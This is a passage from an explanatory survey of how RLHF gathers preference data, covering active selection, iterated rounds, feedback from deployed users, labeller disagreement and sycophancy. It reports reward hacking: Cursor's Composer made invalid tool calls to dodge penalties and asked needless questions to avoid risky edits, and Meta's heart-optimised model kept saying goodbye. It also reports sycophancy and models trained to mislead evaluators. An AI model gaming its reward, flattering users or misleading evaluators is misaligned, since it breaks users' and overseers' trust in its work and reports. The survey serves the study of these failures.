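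Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 answers and used 100 small scoring networks, attached to one shared model, to choose which pair to send to the labeller. Each network predicted which answer in a pair people would prefer, and the method chose the pair with the most varied predictions. For a question about whether a text was positive or negative, it chose "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording.

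Other tests of this idea were less encouraging. Christiano and colleagues also chose clips on which several reward models disagreed, but this made performance worse on some tasks. Ye and Benton found that two methods favouring difficult examples did no better than random selection. However, they were choosing only five to ten examples for a prompt, and performance differed more between two prompts written from the same examples than between selection methods. Selection may matter more when thousands of labels are used for fine-tuning.

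Uncertainty can also be a poor guide if it concerns answers the model should avoid anyway. A reward model's ranking of "$21.50" and "I can't read this" might be uncertain, but resolving that uncertainty wouldn't help a model that can give the correct total. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) therefore proposes choosing comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the differences most relevant to improving the model.

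The question labellers answer also matters. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful reply from each pair. These labels taught the reward model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a difficult request looks like. Some early assistants responded to any sign of unhappiness by recommending therapy. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, so the team planned to ask workers for the best reply instead.

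### Old data and where to restart

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares ways of carrying information from one round to the next. The experiments ran for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the preferences in place of human labellers, and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million parameters.

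Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, ahead of using only the latest batch or a sample of the same size drawn from all the batches. Since that sample also included every round, the advantage seems to come largely from having more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one at the smaller size, but some combinations came close to keeping all the data at the larger size.

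Old comparisons can also be useful because, in the tests of data strategies, each round restarted from the original fine-tuned model, which still makes its old mistakes. A reward model trained only on the latest answers might have few examples of answers that give a subtotal instead of a total, because the latest model seldom confuses them.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. A model trained onward from its latest version became over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, with an average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights led to steady improvement but didn't catch up with restarting within four rounds. However, restarting discards useful progress as well as mistakes, and it requires more computing.

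Continuing from the model's latest version can work if the reward model stays accurate. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned reward models recovered the full gain on both tasks this way, and Asghari and colleagues never restarted in their online schedules. Their reward models had billions of parameters and learned from thousands of labels, so they were probably harder to exploit than the small ones Wolf and colleagues used. But continuing lets any remaining errors build up from round to round.

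### How quickly the returns diminish

For most of the methods that Wolf and colleagues tested, gains levelled off after about three rounds. By then the reward model's scores were close to the simulated labeller's on the answers that training produced, which left less to correct. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round whatever the settings. The experiments used small models and a simulated labeller, so they don't establish three rounds as a general limit.

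The levelling off can also come from how a reward model takes in feedback. In Ye and Benton's work, rewriting the rubric stopped helping after one round, while fine-tuning on the same kind of critiques kept producing gains. The expert's feedback was still useful, but another rewrite of the rubric couldn't convey it.

Asghari and colleagues fitted their results with a curve that has no plateau:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n / a)^(−b)

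Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants that depend on the method. Each doubling of n reduces the remaining losses by the same fraction. If doubling the labels cuts losses by a tenth, a model that loses 30% of comparisons will lose 27% after one doubling and 24.3% after two. Each doubling requires twice as many new labels as the last and produces a slightly smaller improvement.

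The theoretical guarantee is more pessimistic. In a simplified model of the loop, Li and Yan prove that the total reward lost while learning grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where T is the number of comparisons and β sets the balance between reward and distance from the earlier model. With β = 1, the average loss per comparison shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3), so halving this bound takes eight times as many comparisons.

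Images make each extra round of labelling slower. MM-RLHF's annotators would need over 200 hours to label 1,500 new long-answer questions at their original pace. None of the multimodal loops described here collected fresh human labels for later rounds, and the evidence that doing so helps still comes mainly from text.

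## Learning from the users of a deployed product

Users' reactions to a deployed product's answers can provide fresh evidence about its current model without hired labellers. Someone who asks an assistant for the total on a receipt may tap a thumbs-up, ask the same question again or type "No, that's the subtotal". Unlike labellers, users follow no instructions, react for their own reasons and usually see only one answer.

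### What users' reactions record

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a vote between two answers. It is easy to interpret but scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta AI, users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages.

The timing of a rating can also mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's user-created AI characters. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the predictions rewarded flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the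 sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Implicit feedback is an action that the user takes for a purpose other than giving feedback, such as keeping an edit or sending another message. It is plentiful, but the same action can have different causes. People may repeat a question because the answer was wrong or because they have a second receipt to ask about. They may keep a faulty edit because they haven't noticed the fault.

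Conversation length is a risky signal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that optimising for longer conversations improved annotators' overall ratings but tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Optimising for whether the user replied produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages draw replies. Optimising for length combined with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% for the baseline to 8.5%.

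Written corrections carry more information, since a reply like "No, that's the subtotal" identifies the mistake. But developers first have to find them among ordinary messages. *WildReward* (2026) used an AI model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 86% of the messages that were neither positive nor negative were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some complaints were also unjustified, such as when a user objected to the chatbot correctly refusing a sensitive request.

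Even a justified complaint can be hard to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the content of a complaint, such as a request for clarification, helped training more than just knowing the user was unhappy. The content helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

### Predicting a heart

The Bradley-Terry formula needs two answers to the same prompt, but a product usually records one answer and whether the user reacted. Han and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, P[Love], to predict whether a message would receive a heart:

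loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], where p = σ(u(x, y))

Here s is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise, and u is the model's score for answer y to prompt x.

Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, but not in the classifier's loss. If users give hearts to 1% of goodnight messages and 0.01% of receipt totals, the classifier can lower its loss considerably and look accurate by recognising the type of request, without learning which answers are better. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative feedback varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which allowed this shortcut.

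Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took an existing set of preference pairs, kept one randomly chosen answer from each and trained a classifier on those answers. It was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a standard reward model, and the gap shrank with more data. But the random choice made approval equally likely for every prompt, so the classifier could not learn to predict approval from the prompt alone, as it could with real feedback.

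They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the product may both give hearts and return.

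The training set for P[Love] contained a million messages, with hearts oversampled to make up 10% of them. Across ten earlier models, P[Love]'s average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried those models. None of the models had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result couldn't show whether P[Love] would stay accurate once a model was optimised against it.

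They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best, with a KL penalty. Three versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. The researchers compared them in an A/B test by randomly assigning users to versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
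|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. The difference of 0.25 is more informative, since by the formula it corresponds to people choosing the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

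In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. In one example, the version with the lower weight on P[Love] answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with the higher weight sometimes repeated its goodbye in response to a series of unclear messages. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Manual inspection suggested that P[Love] mainly improved tone and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

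P[Love] also sometimes penalised justified refusals, which users seldom reward. Removing some of the unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. Nie and colleagues used their own predictions of user reactions more cautiously, to help choose answers for supervised training, and kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward for reinforcement learning.

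### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands in Cursor, a code editor. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor in March 2026, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Their method uses real sessions instead:

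1. Cursor gives users a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and records how they respond to its work.
2. Its software converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Automatic tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, check the new checkpoint for serious losses in ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

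The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are noisy, so each update still needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor first used the approach on Tab, a smaller model that suggests code as the programmer types. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

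For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes in A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, though the first two are small. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much difference users would notice. If users had kept 80% of edits before, for example, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82%.

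#### Two reward hacks

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward.

Suppose Composer scores 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and has a 20% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing because it is discarded from the training data. The discarded call produces no update, but each penalised failure makes honest attempts less likely, which can make broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

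In the other hack, Composer began asking needless clarifying questions and making fewer edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its score, and asking a question instead avoided that risk. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking more questions never became worse than editing. Staff noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

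#### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because a model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores data, but also makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

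Neither of Cursor's examples met that condition. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the software discarded the evidence. The needless questions probably annoyed some users too, but the reward didn't reflect it. Cursor's staff had to find and fix the gaps.

Even a measure based on real users' behaviour can improve when a model hacks its reward. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, of which 80 are easy and 20 risky, and users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, or 86 edits in total. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 76 of the remaining 80. The share kept rises from 86% to 95%, although Composer has done less useful work. Tracking the number of edits alongside the share kept would reveal the problem.

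Meta's experiment is stronger evidence against the argument. The rate of hearts from real users rose most for the version that kept saying goodbye, so a model with an obvious fault did best on the live measure. The researchers found the hack by reading conversations and counting words.

Users are more likely to expose bad work in coding, because faulty code may crash or fail a test, whereas a user loses nothing by giving a heart to a pleasant goodbye. But Cursor usually receives its feedback within an hour of an edit, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Real users therefore make some reward hacks easier to detect, if developers track measures that the reward leaves out. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge the finished result.

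### Learning from corrected code

When a programmer rewrites a code suggestion, the final code is an example of a better answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used at Tencent Cloud.

The model fills a gap between the code before and after the cursor. Echo follows that gap as the programmer types, until they move to another file or change the surrounding code. It treats whatever is in the gap at that point as the correct completion. This may include many lines the programmer added later, so another model trims it to the part needed at the time of the suggestion. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the model should have suggested anything.

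The model then learns from the remaining examples by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model. Most experiments used 50,000 examples and a model with 6.7 billion parameters. About one example in eleven had an empty answer, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. A larger share of empty answers made it suggest code too rarely.

| Users | Measure | Before Echo | With Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
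| Tencent Cloud | Suggestions accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud | Share of code written by AI | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External | Suggestions accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| External | Share of code written by AI | 36.1% | 40.6% |

Both the acceptance rate and the model's share of the code rose. If the model had raised its acceptance rate by making only easy suggestions, it would probably have written a smaller share of the code. The gains among external users also suggest that the model had learned more than the habits of one company's programmers. However, the Tencent Cloud results came from successive months as the researchers refined the method, so changes in the programmers' work may have contributed.

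A programmer's final edit can still be a poor training example. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes leave a temporary compromise in place. A programmer preparing a demonstration might write the total of $23.22 directly into the program, and Echo could treat that shortcut as the correct code. If a programmer accepts a mediocre suggestion unchanged, training reinforces the model's own output.

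### Learning from written outcomes

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a model to learn from text that describes what happened, without a score or a corrected answer. After trying some tasks, the model reads the records and writes general lessons, such as "stepping on H ends the game". Training then builds these lessons into the model's weights.

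For this step, a frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher and receives the lessons in its prompt. The model in training does not. It writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's:

loss = average over t of KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t))

Here e is the set of lessons, x is the task so far and y_<t is the response before token t. The KL term, which keeps the model near its starting point in standard RLHF, instead pulls it towards a copy that has the lessons in its prompt, so that the model can eventually act on the lessons without being given them. The updated model then collects new records, and the process repeats.

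The researchers tested the method on two small text games with the rules removed from the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The table shows the share of games the models won.

| Game and model | Source of lessons | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion parameters | Own attempts | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
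| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion | Own attempts | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion | A 4-billion-parameter model | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |

The summarising step was essential on Sokoban, where training on the raw records instead of the lessons gave a win rate of only 7.8%. The smaller model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, and the researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been too advanced for it. Further rounds of training improved results again, and by the third round the smaller model's responses on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. Its ability to follow unrelated instructions stayed close to its original level.

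No human users took part. The games' feedback showed clearly whether a move was legal or had led into a hole, whereas a user who says "that's wrong" may be mistaken or may have changed their mind. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from real complaints, which suggests that learning from users' words will be harder.

### Selection as a hidden reward

Users can influence later models even when the developer collects no feedback. People publish some chatbot answers and discard others, and developers may later train on the published ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a program that checked solutions in place of these users.

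A 4-billion-parameter model attempted 1,000 problems in each of three planning tasks: rearranging blocks, directing Mars rovers and solving Sokoban puzzles. A program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers selected the shortest one for each problem. They fine-tuned the model on these and on solutions from earlier rounds, then repeated the process. After five rounds, the model solved 196% more block problems, 401% more rover problems and 196% more Sokoban puzzles.

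Selection produced most of the gain on the blocks problems. The average number solved rose from 52 to 154 with selection, and the last generation was trained on 356 solutions. The average rose only to 79 without selection, although training used 4,017 attempts. The later models also found longer plans, so they had learned more than how to format an answer. But every generation practised on the same problems the researchers used to measure progress, so these figures don't measure how well the models would do on new ones.

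Corrêa and colleagues prove that this kind of fine-tuning is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Its update follows the direction:

E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it. If R is 1 for selected answers and 0 for the rest, only the selected answers contribute to the update, which is then the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on those answers. Selecting answers therefore has the same effect as rewarding them.

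With human users, R becomes the chance that someone keeps or publishes an answer, and nobody has written down what determines it. Suppose a chatbot gives accurate answers 90% of the time and funny but false ones 10% of the time. Users publish 2% of the accurate answers and 6% of the funny ones, so funny answers make up 25% of published answers. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers users published from the previous model, the share of funny answers rises from 10% to 25%, then to 50% and 75%.

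The researchers warn that such a hidden reward could work against safety training and that biases in selection could build up over generations. Their experiments show how selection can change a model, but the program selected only correct solutions, so the results don't show how strong or harmful the effect of real users' choices would be.

### Votes on images and vision prompts

Arena runs public leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. Its predecessor, Chatbot Arena, added questions about images in June 2024 and collected more than 17,000 votes on them in two weeks, according to LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024). These votes avoid one weakness of hearts and thumbs-ups because each voter compares two answers to the same prompt.

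Arena now trains reward models on the votes for text, vision, image generation and coding. Its AutoEval system uses them to rank a new model before enough people have voted. The new model answers real users' prompts, the reward model scores its answers against a rival's, and the system converts the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer one answer to the other.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The correlation with rankings from human votes exceeded 0.98. When the true gap between two models was more than 10 points on Arena's scale, AutoEval identified the better one over 90% of the time. As with Meta's P[Love], this shows that the scores can predict votes on new models, but not how well they would do so if developers trained models against them.

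For image generation, Arena used more than 3 million preference pairs. It reports that the resulting model beat the next-best model of its type by more than nine points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Arena gives no separate accuracy figure for questions about images.

Votes are also ambiguous in ways that more data won't fix. A tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, and a vote after a long conversation may depend on something that happened several turns earlier. Arena adds that users' expectations change over time, so a reward model has to learn from recent votes without losing the useful information in older ones.

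Voters may also reward attractive pictures that don't match the prompt. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Arena, tested 11 image generators on 310 difficult prompts from its users. They turned each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions. If the answer to "Is there a cup?" was no, "Is the cup blue?" automatically failed. Recraft V4 came fourth on this test and Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth, but Recraft ranked lower on the public leaderboard, at 29th to Hunyuan's 15th.

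The researchers conclude that votes are a weak guide to how closely a picture follows its prompt, but their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.65 across the 11 generators, which suggests a moderate link. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts, which averaged 430 words and were deliberately harder than most that voters judge.

Their training experiment gives more direct evidence of the risk. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a reward model built from about a million human preferences collected outside Arena. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while the score on the yes-or-no questions fell by about 14%.

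Combining the two kinds of reward worked better. For another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the researchers combined the yes-or-no questions with PickScore, which was also trained on people's choices. They normalised each reward separately within a group of pictures before adding them, so that the one with the larger spread wouldn't dominate. PickScore rose by 3.5% and the score on the questions by 10.5%. Training on the questions alone raised the score on the questions by only 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

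Increased use of a product is weaker evidence of image quality than a vote on the images. When Meta let users of its AI characters request images, a measure of how regularly people used the product rose by 1.7% in a week-long test. A later version also made images without being asked, and the measure rose by a further 2.1%, though other changes contributed. Nie and colleagues still relied on annotators to judge whether an image suited the point in the conversation where it appeared and whether the instructions to the image generator reflected what the user had said.

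## Learning the judges' taste instead of the task

A reward model learns to predict people's choices, even when those choices have little to do with how well an answer performs the task. Labellers may disagree because they want different things, or they may share a bias, such as favouring answers that agree with the user. A well-argued answer may also persuade them of something false. The dataset records all the resulting choices as ordinary preferences, so the reward model learns from all of them in the same way.

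More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. They don't resolve disagreements about what people want, and they make the reward model fit any bias the judges share more exactly.

### How far labellers agree

The labellers who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test. Labellers in this group agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons and, like the first group, strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. The reward models also lost little accuracy when predicting the preferences of labellers whose data they had not been trained on. This is good evidence that training had not simply fitted the preferences particular to the roughly 40 people who supplied the data.

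However, both groups came through the same vendors, so the test couldn't detect tastes they shared. One such taste probably came from the researchers' instructions, which told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that labellers rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. A new labeller who followed the same instructions would probably reward hedging too.

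Later measurements of agreement are similar. For *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, 16 native English speakers with university degrees compared pairs of answers. Agreement was 67% overall and ranged from about 60% to 74% across task types.

Suppose labellers split 60–40 in favour of answer A over answer B, as with the two explanations of superposition. The answers' scores then differ by only about 0.4, but training can magnify that gap. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches the labellers' choices. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, so people who prefer B almost never get it.

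Some recent reward models predict a range of scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that predicts an average score and a spread. It learns from the share of people who chose each answer in a comparison instead of the majority verdict. A single average and spread can still misrepresent people who fall into opposing camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that judgments often cluster this way when people disagree. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and it did so more often on examples that divided people more.

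A model's accuracy at predicting the majority label is a poor test of how well it predicts disagreement among annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways of using a language model to predict how annotators would split. Asking the model what proportion of annotators would choose each label worked better for predicting disagreement, while sampling its answer repeatedly worked better for predicting the majority label.

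Even if developers could predict disagreement perfectly, they would still have to decide what to train for. Standard reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so they must choose whether to maximise average approval, protect the least satisfied group or give different users different answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that treats this choice as a value judgement rather than a neutral technical step. It also cites *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) as evidence that labellers' demographics, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can change how the trained model behaves.

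### Whose preferences the data contains

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The models reflected the views of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly.

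*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly from 2023, on similar questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a poll question, and a formula converted the scores into percentages. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which left-leaning feedback alone would not explain.

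The method may explain part of the shared ranking. If a reward model's scores are close together, the percentages come out nearly even, and an even split looks most like a group whose members are divided. Several reward models could then match the same groups most closely even if they scored different answers highest.

Recruiting more varied labellers also helps little if all the answers they compare express the same outlook. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and self-expression or economic and physical security. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within each country,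 but the models' English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot produces four secular replies, labellers cannot record a preference for a religious one, no matter how many of the labellers are religious.

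When the researchers changed the prompt to ask a model for four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. Models learned people's values better from these more varied answers from a single model than from ordinary samples from 21 models. The researchers used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries.

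### A shared liking for agreement

Researchers have studied sycophancy more closely than any other shared bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in 15,000 human comparisons from the early Claude project. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, but people also favoured truthful answers.

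The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, the model scored three kinds of reply to a user who stated the misconception: a persuasive answer that agreed, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the error. The agreeing answer beat the bare correction 95% of the time. The correction with an explanation usually beat the agreeing answer, but lost to it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

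The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, while the researchers used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer. Crowd workers who compared the same kinds of answer usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions.

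#### How training amplifies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model makes sycophancy more common. Suppose a user uploads the receipt and writes, "I think the total was $21.50." The reference model wrongly agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β). Agreement rises from 20% to 40% with β = 0.5 and to 97% with β = 0.1.

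If corrections score 0.5 higher instead, the same training with β = 0.5 reduces agreement to 8%. The reward therefore determines whether agreement rises or falls, and the strength of training determines how far. If the reference model never agrees with the error, training has no agreement to amplify.

In practice, scores vary within each group of answers. Under light training, the difference between the groups' average scores determines whether agreement increases, but under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase it. The difference between the averages also depends on how decisively people choose. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in each of nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so a reward model that fits these votes exactly will score corrections higher on average, although agreement won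 nine of the ten pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score answers that agree with a false claim above answers that correct it, generating 64 of each for every question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so an average over all questions could hide both effects.

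#### When agreement is right

Users are often correct, so a preference for agreeing answers isn't necessarily a bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore graded both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with its rival in three sets of human judgements:

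| Dataset | Judges | Agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (early Claude project) | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which was appropriate. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3-point advantage in HH-RLHF and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judges, so the comparison can't show that the choice of labellers caused the difference.

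#### Sycophancy before preference training

Most sycophancy may arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

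This is strong evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. But the three open models used DPO or a similar method, so the study doesn't test the effect of training against a separate reward model that scores agreement more highly. Some of the labellers' tastes may also enter during fine-tuning, because developers often fine-tune on answers written by existing models, which may themselves have learned from preferences.

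Later training can also increase sycophancy. The OLMo 3 model agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after a final stage with verifiable rewards.

Newer models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to invite misplaced agreement, and the models agreed inappropriately in between 0.2% and 48% of cases. When a short profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate rose for every model, by an average of seven points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase depended on the match between the profile and the message, not just on the extra text. The users were synthetic and the messages deliberately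 difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

### Answers that become more convincing

A labeller who wants only the correct answer can still choose a wrong one if the argument for it is good enough. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more likely. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

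- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

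They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
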